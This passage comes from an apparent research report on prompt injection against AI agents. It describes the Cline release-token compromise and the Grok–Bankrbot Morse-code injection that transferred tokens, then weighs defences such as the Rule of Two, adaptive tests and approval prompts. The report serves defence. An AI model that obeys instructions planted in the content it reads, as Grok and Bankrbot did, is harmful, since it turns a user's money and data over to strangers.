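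The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, the agent framework described earlier. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs who considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start it. But the intruder chose what to publish, and could have used the same token to deliver malware to the same machines.

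It's also uncertain whether the intruder got the token through the agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the intruder found Khan's test before he published it and used the same injection. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he calls the agent only the most obvious route. Cline's account explains how the attack could have worked but doesn't show that this intruder used it.

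Cline has since removed the agent and the shared cache from its release process, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to a particular release job. It now checks that revoked credentials no longer work. Any future agent of this kind will have read access but won't be able to run commands.

The clearest theft by injection happened on 4 May 2026. Bankrbot, a bot run by the cryptocurrency trading service Bankr, takes orders written in ordinary language in posts on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how someone posted a message in Morse code and tagged Grok, the xAI model that answers questions on X. Grok decoded the message and posted the result, an instruction to Bankrbot to transfer three billion DRB tokens, and Bankrbot made the transfer.

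Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and treats posts from the account as orders from the wallet's owner. Grok's account had one of these wallets, and any stranger could get Grok to post text. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, the wallet also held a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights. Bankr had once blocked orders in Grok's replies to prevent prompt injections, but left the block out of the latest version of its agent. Like the email agent in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Bankrbot treated another agent's output as a genuine request.

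OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value of the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. A Bankr developer said 80% had been returned, which would leave a loss of $30,000 to $40,000. Bankr restored the block and advised people who run agents with wallets to limit which computers can connect and to stop the agents from taking orders from replies. Like Cline's repairs, these measures reduce the agent's authority and don't depend on recognising malicious messages.

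Two weeks later, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* estimates the loss at $170,000 or more. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, attributed the breach to another injection through Grok. He relied partly on Bankrbot's explanation, which is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible account of an event it has no record of. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that one victim suspected stolen private keys, and that Bankr told users to set up new wallets on clean devices and check for malware. That advice makes more sense if the attacker had the keys than if the cause was an injection, but the cause remains unconfirmed. Bankr promised to repay all the victims.

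### Why there has been no large disaster

In August 2026, an author from the security company Sophos wrote in SC Media that there had not yet been a "high-profile, widely understood, enterprise-scale catastrophe" from prompt injection. That still appears to be true in early December. Two later breaches made news because an AI agent was involved, but in both the agent apparently worked for the attacker. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) covers the other breach, in November.

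The number of known losses from hijacked agents depends on more than the quality of the guardrails:

known losses = attempts × success rate × share of losses noticed and reported.

Ten known losses could come from 10,000 attempts if 1% succeed and a tenth of those successes are discovered. They could also come from 100 attempts against far worse guardrails, if 20% succeed and half of those successes are discovered.

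Guardrails and better models have probably helped. Khodayari and colleagues tested injections from their collection on 13 models that were summarising web pages. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. But most of these injections were crude, reused texts. Capable people who attacked live products have usually succeeded, though researchers have little reason to publish failed attempts.

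A shortage of serious attackers explains more. Google notes that criminals consider whether an attack is worth it, and that until recently even a hijacked system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. Thieves also have easier methods. The agent in the November attacks got into one company with a working credential left in deleted code and into another through an exposed management page, without needing to trick an AI assistant. The shortage could end quickly as more agents get access to money and files. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target agents.

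Some losses have probably gone unnoticed. Skilled attackers can hide a hijacking from the user, as the Gray Swan competition showed, and the known incidents were unusually public. Cline's intruder published a package that anyone could inspect, and the Bankr thief gave the order on X and moved the tokens on a public ledger. Outsiders wouldn't see a customer list being stolen by email. If the small firm's assistant paid a false invoice, the owner would probably report ordinary invoice fraud, and perhaps nobody would ever check whether hidden text had caused the payment. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft says that nobody used EchoLeak to reach customer data, but outsiders can't verify that.

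Nobody has published figures that would distinguish between these explanations, such as how many attacks agents in real use face or how many firms check for them. The small number of known losses is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, especially against an attacker who adapts. Such attackers are becoming cheaper to run. In the failed attack on Perplexity, the company found 37 points in the attacking agent's files where the agent had declared an approach a dead end. The agent later returned to 19 of them and used them to try something new.

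## Why are agents often given access before they are tested this way?

Organisations probably often connect agents to their mailboxes and files before anyone has tested them against an adaptive attacker, though no published survey seems to have measured how often. The best-supported explanations are that such a test has no agreed form and that the main official guidance doesn't require one. Some evidence also suggests that broad permissions are the easy default. Explanations based on reassuring scores, lost usefulness or who bears the losses are plausible but so far mostly conjecture.

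### What surveys have measured

For *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online in May and June. Of those at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it isn't neutral. Its published results don't cover what the agents can do or whether anyone attacked them before they went live.

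In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* credited McKinsey with the finding that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% govern it, but didn't name a report. McKinsey's 2026 results contain neither finding. The 80% in those results is the share of respondents who said AI had made them more productive. A year earlier, McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* put adoption at 88%, up from 78% in 2024, so the 80% may be the 2024 figure rounded up. The origin of the 10% is unclear, and it's best not to rely on it until someone identifies the survey question behind it.

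Other surveys of AI governance give very different answers. AuditBoard, which sells audit and risk software, surveyed more than 400 governance and audit staff in four countries. HRD's *Few employers have fully implemented AI governance* reports that, in this survey, 82% of companies made moderate to extensive use of AI and 25% had fully operational governance programmes. Trustmarque, a British IT services company, put the UK figures at 93% and 7%, according to Digitalisation World's *AI adoption outpaces governance*. Deloitte's *AI at a crossroads*, which drew on nearly 900 senior leaders, found that more than 90% of organisations could improve their AI governance. That finding is less informative because almost any organisation could improve.

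All three companies sell services to organisations worried about governance. "Governance" can also mean little more than a written policy and a committee, so a firm could have a fully operational governance programme even if nobody has ever attacked its agent.

### What developers disclose

The evidence about the companies that make agents is better. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers, most of them at universities, used public documents and developers' corrections and didn't test the agents.

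They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. Buyers of the others could at best read a report on the underlying model, although the software around a model can change its behaviour considerably. The gaps were largest for products sold to businesses, where 66% of safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

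Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish. HubSpot, for example, hired a security firm to try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results, so customers can't tell whether the firm tried prompt injection. Customers may also test a product themselves when its maker has published nothing. The index is now a year old, and it shows that most buyers had little evidence to go on, but it doesn't show how many connected an untested agent.

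Staufer and colleagues also found that on six of the business platforms, a new email or a change in a database can start an agent, which then works without any human involvement. If the small firm's assistant paid invoices this way as they arrived, a stranger could decide when it starts work as well as what it reads.

Some agents have gone live with weaknesses that an attacker could find. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Cline's bug-sorting agent were in use when outside researchers broke them. This doesn't prove that nobody ran an adaptive test first, since a test can miss an attack.

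### What official documents require

Neither CAISI's work nor Article 15 of the EU's AI Act specifically requires an adaptive test. CAISI's own hijacking experiments showed how much adapting can matter. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, CAISI concluded from them that evaluations need to anticipate weaknesses nobody has found yet. But CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards and doesn't regulate companies.

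In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The questions include how to assess a particular agent's security, how mature the available methods are, and how many developers and users follow existing guidelines. The request imposes no requirements. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies. According to the Technology Policy Institute, which published their review, the most common position was that NIST should add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than create a new one.

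NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) followed in February, with plans for voluntary guidelines, security evaluations and research on how agents identify themselves. NIST and its partners published several related documents in October. Their titles use "super intelligence" because an executive order had by then required federal agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence".

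NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes closest to recommending adaptive tests. It advises operators to have people and AI systems red-team their controls before deploying them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Red-teamers usually revise their attacks as they go, so a company that took this advice seriously would run something like an adaptive test.

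However, the practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. They also address agents that exceed their instructions without an outsider's involvement. The definition of a "control incident" excludes anything an agent does at an adversary's direction, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that actions caused by a prompt injection therefore count as instructed. If a prompt injection in an invoice made the small firm's assistant pay a fraudster, that wouldn't be a control incident, though it could still be an ordinary security incident.

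On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities and access. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as keeping each agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and involving people when the stakes are high. NIST warns that "guardrails alone are insufficient", apparently using the word more narrowly than this report does, since it also recommends limits on access. It acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet all ten principles. Following them would reduce the harm a hijacked agent could do, but wouldn't test whether someone can hijack it.

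More detailed guidance is taking longer. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project is adapting the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. On 20 October 2026, fourteen months after NIST released the project's concept paper, both agent versions were still proposals. The only outline available for comment covered predictive AI.

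Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law, unlike the American documents. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses, and it mentions inputs designed to make a model err. These duties begin in December 2027. A company would struggle to show that its system resists attackers without attacking it. But the article sets no attack budget or maximum success rate and doesn't require the attacker to adapt, so a company might argue that a static test is enough. "High-risk" refers to particular uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, so an assistant that pays a small firm's invoices would probably not be covered.

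### No agreed test and few skilled testers

A firm that wants an adaptive test has to choose an attacker, a budget and a definition of success, and developers make these choices differently. NIST was still asking the public how to assess agents in January and hadn't drafted its agent controls by October, which is good evidence that no standard test exists. A buyer can ask whether a vendor has a common security certificate, but there is no equivalent for resistance to adaptive attacks.

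NIST has also launched a testbed that evaluates models on data it keeps secret, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Keeping the data secret doesn't by itself make a test adaptive.

Skilled attackers seem to be scarce. A few contestants produced a large share of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition, and even Anthropic uses outside red-teamers. But nobody has published figures on how many firms wanted an adaptive test and couldn't find or afford someone to run it. Inexpensive automated attackers such as AutoDojo should make testing easier, although they will miss some attacks that people find.

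It's also often unclear who should do the testing. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as the joint product of the platform's provider and its customer. The provider can't foresee everything customers will connect to the agent, and customers can't inspect the model. In the small firm's case, the model's developer can attack the model and the assistant's maker can attack the standard product. Only the owner knows that this assistant can open the customer list and pay bills, and he is probably the least able to attack it. This seems a strong explanation for small firms, though it is based on how companies build agents, not on a study of their decisions.

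Some security measures also need a running agent. In the guidance that Help Net Security covered, Amazon Web Services staff and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to record at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before adjusting their detection rules. They recommend starting with the riskiest agents, which keep working while their activity is recorded. Adaptive tests don't require this wait, because testers can run them on a copy of the agent with dummy accounts.

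Agents may be following an old pattern in software, where security has often come late. In its reply to NIST, the Computing Community Consortium said that much cybersecurity work has historically been done after an application was designed or deployed, and asked NIST to create incentives for companies to build security in from the start.

### Broad permissions as the default

Agents often reach sensitive data with shared or borrowed credentials, according to Biometric Update. Sharing a login is quicker than setting up a restricted account. If the owner of the small firm signs the assistant in to his own mailbox, it works within a minute. For a restricted account, someone has to decide which folders the assistant needs and limit the account to those.

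Several cases fit this explanation. Many users of Claude Desktop choose "Always Allow" when the app asks them to confirm tool calls. Cline's agent could run any command, although its job was to sort bug reports. Staufer and colleagues found documented limits on tool permissions for only eight of the 30 agents, and no documented guardrails for nine.

Defaults vary. HubSpot requires approval for an agent's actions unless the customer changes the setting, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. Broad access is common among the documented cases, but the evidence doesn't show what share of all agents have it.

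Employees sometimes connect AI tools to company accounts without telling anyone, a practice known as "shadow AI". The security team can't test an agent it doesn't know about. In 2025 research by IBM, cited by Help Net Security, organisations with a lot of ungoverned shadow AI paid $670,000 more per data breach on average. Shadow AI didn't necessarily cause the higher costs, since these organisations may have been less careful in other ways too. IBM also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

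### Scores, usefulness and losses

Low attack success rates in static tests could give buyers false confidence, especially when they hear of so few real losses. Vendors publish such rates, and news headlines have presented a rate of zero as proof of safety. But there seem to be no studies of how buyers use these figures, and most of the agents in the index had no published safety results to reassure buyers. Compliance certificates may do more to reassure business customers. All but five of the agents had some documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. These standards cover how a company manages information security generally, and a company can meet them without testing whether its agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice.

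Guardrails can also make agents less useful, as the tests of CaMeL and Progent showed. That gives firms a reason to leave a guardrail out, but it doesn't fully explain why they would skip testing, since testing doesn't stop the agent from doing its job. A manager might avoid testing for fear that the results would force the firm to restrict a popular tool, though there is no direct evidence of this.

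Cost could be a more direct reason. In McKinsey's survey, about one in ten respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of agents. Long adaptive tests and guardrails that need extra model calls would add to those costs, but McKinsey didn't report whether anyone had cut security to save money.

The argument about who bears the losses is a standard one in economics. Suppose a test costs C and would reduce expected losses by L, and the firm bears a share s of those losses. The test saves the firm money only if

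s × L > C,

but it saves money for everyone taken together if L > C. If a test costs £4,000 and prevents £10,000 in expected losses, it's worth running. But if £7,000 of those losses would fall on customers whose data leaked, the firm would save only £3,000 and lose £1,000 by testing.

Losses can fall on people outside the company, as in Cline's case, where the unauthorised package went to developers who had no say in what Cline's agent could do. But companies also bear some losses. Bankr promised to repay its victims, and a firm that pays a false invoice loses its own money. It is unknown whether the people who approve agents reason this way.

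### Organisations that wait

Some organisations hold back from adopting agents because of security concerns. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to CAISI widely agreed that these concerns are a barrier to adoption. The respondents chose to take part, and some, such as Amazon and Microsoft, sell agents, so their replies don't show how many organisations are holding back.

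In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood argue that many businesses and government agencies are delaying their adoption of AI agents, with US agencies the worst affected. They write for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants faster adoption. They cite NIST as stating that security concerns in US agencies "hinder adoption today", but NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* uses those words about adoption in general.

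Crovitz and colleagues also cite the Department of Labor's chief AI officer, who said that agents need stronger safety and security measures than other AI tools, but this doesn't show that the department has delayed anything. They base the claim that many organisations delay or abandon agents because security standards are lacking on a blog post from Cisco, which sells security products. Some delay is likely, but its extent is unknown. Smaller organisations' flat adoption rate in McKinsey's survey could reflect security fears, cost or a lack of interest.

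Some organisations can delay while others rush, and the delays may even make untested agents look more typical. Suppose 100 organisations want an agent and 40 insist on an adaptive test first. If those 40 can't get the test and wait, all the agents in use will belong to the 60 that didn't insist.

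## What should be settled before an agent is given access?

Before connecting an agent to a mailbox or a bank account, the owner should work out what an attacker could take if the model did everything the attacker asked, and then limit that with controls outside the model. Two well-known design rules help because they limit what an agent can do, regardless of how well it resists injections. Many designs also rely on a person to approve risky actions, but experiments suggest that people do this badly when requests are frequent.

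### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three capabilities is missing.

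Willison wrote mainly for people who connect tools from different makers. When a vendor learns of a leak in its own product, it usually blocks the route the data takes out, but it can't do that for a combination of tools a customer has put together. Willison doesn't trust detectors to protect those combinations. Vendors often advertise that their detectors catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

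The small firm's assistant has all three capabilities, since it reads strangers' email, can open the customer list and can send messages. The owner could comply by stopping it from sending messages and blocking its web access, because even a request for an image can carry data in its web address. Or he could block its access to the files and old mail and let it keep handling new invoices. It would then have little private data to leak, but an invoice with false bank details could still make it pay a fraudster.

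An assistant that can't send anything can still be attacked. In the contract-deadline example from Dziemian and colleagues, the injection only had to make the agent mark an email as read. Willison later acknowledged that the trifecta covers only the theft of data.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of attack. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

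- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" includes making a payment, deleting a record or marking an email as read. A new session starts with an empty context, so text from the last one can't influence it. If a job needs all three properties in one session, a person or another reliable check must approve what the agent does.

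An assistant that reads a stranger's invoice (A), has access to the bank account (B) and makes the payment (C) would break the rule unless someone supervised it. The rule therefore covers the false invoice, which the trifecta can miss. Meta describes three ways for an email agent to comply, which the small firm could adapt as follows.

| Properties kept | What the assistant can do | What an attacker could still do |
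|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read all mail and files, and draft replies and payments for the owner to approve | Put a false claim in a summary or draft and hope the owner approves it |
| B and C | Send mail and pay bills, but read only messages from trusted senders | Write from a trusted supplier's hijacked mailbox |
| A and C | Read and answer strangers' mail, with no access to files, old mail or the bank | Make it send spam or false promises in the firm's name |

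Willison welcomed the rule as an improvement on his own, but soon added that Meta was wrong to mark the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent with both can do harm without any private data. It's also easy to misjudge which properties an agent has. A designer might have classed Cline's bug-sorting agent as having only A and C, since it had no permission to change the company's code, but the agent could reach the publishing credentials through the shared cache.

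The rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers, which Meta considers a less serious outcome. But a false report about a supplier's bank details could cost the small firm as much as a hijacked payment.

### Do useful agents need all three?

Both rules forbid much of what people want agents for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that agents on long, complex tasks have to deal repeatedly with several parties, data sources and tools. Meta concedes that some popular uses are hard to fit into its rule, such as background processes where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Paying invoices is another difficult case, because the agent has to read a stranger's document and then use the bank account.

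A detector doesn't make the combination safe. The same paper tested Meta's detector, Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 emails. Some included a clause claiming an authority that the user hadn't granted, while the others had a neutral clause in its place. Given one email of each kind, the detector would rate the one with the false claim as more suspicious only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

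The objection is weaker for single steps than for whole jobs. The firm could have one session read the invoice without any tools and return only an amount, an invoice number and an account number. Ordinary code could then check the account number against the firm's supplier records and make the payment. The code must reject anything but those three fields, because free text could carry an injection into the next step, as it did between the two agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Meta also lets an agent change properties partway through a session. For example, it could search the web and then permanently lose its outside connection before opening confidential files.

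Splitting the job doesn't help when outside text decides which actions to take, as when the owner tells the assistant to do whatever the accountant's email asks. The owner should do such jobs himself or approve each action.

### From a list of losses to a live agent

The owner can start by listing what the assistant could reach and which losses he couldn't undo. A useful measure is the "maximum completed effect", which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines as the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a separate decision. For the small firm's assistant as first set up, that is an empty bank account and a leaked customer list.

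Next, he should limit each tool's permissions. Mailbox access can include searching, moving, deleting and sending messages, but the assistant needs only search to find last week's invoices. OpenAI also advises testing permissions in combination, since reading customer records and sending mail may each look acceptable alone but together allow a leak.

Even narrow permissions can allow too much. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. A fraudster could send a renewal notice that looks as routine, so the rules should cover which bills the agent may pay as well as how much it may spend.

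Limits belong outside the model, as close as possible to what they protect. A £2,000 payment limit should therefore be set in the payment software, not in the system prompt. The owner could get a similar effect by giving the assistant a separate bank account that holds only enough money for the week's bills.

The adaptive test needs a copy of the full setup, with the same model, tools, permissions and detector, but with a dummy mailbox, invented customers and a bank account that moves no real money. The attackers should know the rules, see how the copy responds and try to cause every loss on the owner's list. OpenAI recommends hiding malicious instructions in otherwise useful content, then checking the affected system to confirm that the limit held. In this test, that means looking at the dummy bank account, because the assistant's own report could be wrong. An owner who can't arrange such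 a test should ask the assistant's maker for its test results and set stricter limits on anything the maker hasn't tested.

He can use the same copy to measure clean utility. He might run last month's invoices through it with every limit switched on, and count how many the assistant pays correctly, how many it leaves unpaid and how often it asks him a question. If the assistant fails too often, redesigning the limits now is better than having someone switch them off later. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people toward less controlled tools.

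Access can then grow in stages. The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts agents into four levels. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, summarises the first three as read-only work, work in which a person approves every action, and work that a person starts and may then supervise. The fourth is full autonomy. The small firm's assistant could begin by listing the invoices that are due, then prepare payments for the owner to approve, and later pay known suppliers up to a limit. The owner might never let it pay a new supplier by itself. Granting access by type of action seems safer than moving the whole agent up a level, because paying a known supplier is much less risky than changing that supplier's bank details.

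Before each increase in an agent's access, OpenAI recommends writing down how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions, and which actions need approval. A month without incidents may only mean that no skilled attacker tried anything, so it isn't a good enough reason to grant more access.

Test results also go out of date. A new model may be easier to hijack than the one before it, as Opus 4.8 was compared with Opus 4.7 when neither had safeguards, and an update may give a read-only tool the ability to write. OpenAI advises keeping new abilities switched off until someone has reviewed them. AWS tells developers to record the model version, settings and test results for every version of a prompt. Those records would also show which results still apply. Guardrails change too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026),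 new sessions on several plans switched in August from asking the user to approve actions to having an automated check review them.

### How the SANS and AWS guidance compares

The September 2026 guidance from AWS staff and a SANS Institute fellow matches much of this sequence. According to Help Net Security, the measure they consider most important is "default-deny", which means refusing every tool call unless a rule allows it. They don't accept a system prompt as a control and advise against giving any one component all three capabilities in the trifecta. AWS's *Agentic security* adds that each agent should have its own identity and temporary credentials.

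The guidance is more useful for responding to an attack already under way. It recommends software that automatically suspends an agent when it crosses a threshold, and backups that the agent's credentials can't access. Even a small firm can afford such backups.

The guidance differs mainly in timing, because it is for companies that already have agents running or in development. Neither AWS's summary nor Help Net Security's account mentions an adaptive test before access or a measurement of clean utility. The guidance relies more on monitoring, and an attack during the first 30 days of recording might go unnoticed and even be recorded as normal behaviour. Help Net Security regards default-deny as the protection during that period. That is reasonable if the rules block the call the attacker wants, and an adaptive test is the best way to check.

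### Do people read what they approve?

Meta's rule and the guidance from SANS and AWS all leave some of the riskiest decisions to a person. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

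Anthropic used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so people protecting their own files might do better. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers did worse after many prompts, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Other studies have found similar habits. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

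More informative approval prompts seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions, half of them unsafe. In an example close to the small firm's case, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some supplier invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

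Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details of the tool call approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the user's original instruction and a full log approved 32.5%. A fourth group approved 24.2% after seeing the same facts as the third, but with the combined effect summed up in a short statement. The difference between the third and fourth groups could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. The fourth group also took about twice as long over each decision as the first and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

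In a study where half the requests were unsafe, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions even with the best prompt. The small firm's owner might see one attack among hundreds of genuine requests, and so would have much less reason to look closely.

Setting rules in advance isn't enough if the rules only tell the software to ask for approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, though no attacker was involved. People who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their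 140 rules, and when the software asked about actions beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of the requests.

### Which actions merit a prompt?

Asking a person to approve an action is worth the interruption when the action is rare and hard to undo, and the person has information the software lacks. In the small firm, such actions could include adding a payee, changing a supplier's bank details, exceeding the payment limit or sending a file to a new recipient. The software practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) were similarly reluctant to let agents take destructive actions, use privileged access or sensitive data, or do anything outside the task. Ordinary code can allow routine payments to known suppliers without asking, and block some actions outright, such as emailing the whole customer list to anyone outside the firm.

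The software should fill in the approval prompt from the tool call, because an injection may have influenced the agent's description of what it is doing. For a payment, the prompt should show where the account number came from and which account the firm paid last time. If the two accounts differ, the owner should phone the supplier on a number he already has, since nothing in the email can confirm the change.

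Grouping decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but the higher rate suggests that they read them. The owner might therefore check a single list of payments every Friday more carefully than ten separate prompts.

A firm can test its approval process as well as its software. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a request. It also recommends planting faulty requests, which the software blocks even if a reviewer approves them. If the owner approves a planted change of bank details, the firm can't rely on his approval to stop a real one.

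### A year of hostile email

The following figures are assumed. The small firm's assistant receives ten hostile messages a week, or 520 a year, and each has a 0.2% chance of making it attempt a payment to the attacker. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − 0.998⁵²⁰ ≈ 65%.

The expected number of successes is 520 × 0.002 = 1.04.

Assume also that the bank account holds £30,000, that the attacker takes as much as he can, and that the firm refills the account after each theft. The owner checks the account every evening and stops the assistant if anything is wrong. An attack counts as a success if it hijacks the assistant, whether or not the payment goes through.

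| Limits on payments | Chance of at least one hijacking | Average loss per hijacking | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | £30,000 | £31,200 |
| Cap of £2,000 a day | 65% | £2,000 | £2,080 |
| Cap, and the owner decides on payees not on the approved list | 65% | about £1,730 | about £1,800 |
| Cap, and software refuses payees not on the list | 65% | £0 | £0 |

The third row assumes that the owner refuses 13.6% of fraudulent requests, the same rate as Anthropic's testers. They were judging computer commands, not payments, so his true rate could be quite different. But if he did no better, asking him would prevent only a small part of the loss, while a list that the software enforces would prevent all of it.

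The zero in the last row applies only to payments to a stranger's account. An attacker could still steal data, make the assistant overpay a genuine supplier, or try to trick the owner into adding a new payee. The assistant must also be unable to change the payee list.

The cap protects the account only if someone notices the theft in time. If the owner checked the account only once a month, a thief taking £2,000 a day could empty it in 15 days.

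The 65% figure assumes that the messages succeed or fail independently, and the true chance could be higher or lower. If the 520 messages are copies of a few texts that never work on the model, the chance is much lower. An adaptive attacker has a higher chance because he learns from each failure. He might practise on his own copy of the assistant until he has an invoice that works 30% of the time. Sending it three times would then give him a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of at least one success, about the same as a year of the cruder messages. Once an invoice works, he will probably send it again. With the cap, the first success costs the firm at most £2,000, and the owner can stop the assistant that evening before it makes a second payment.
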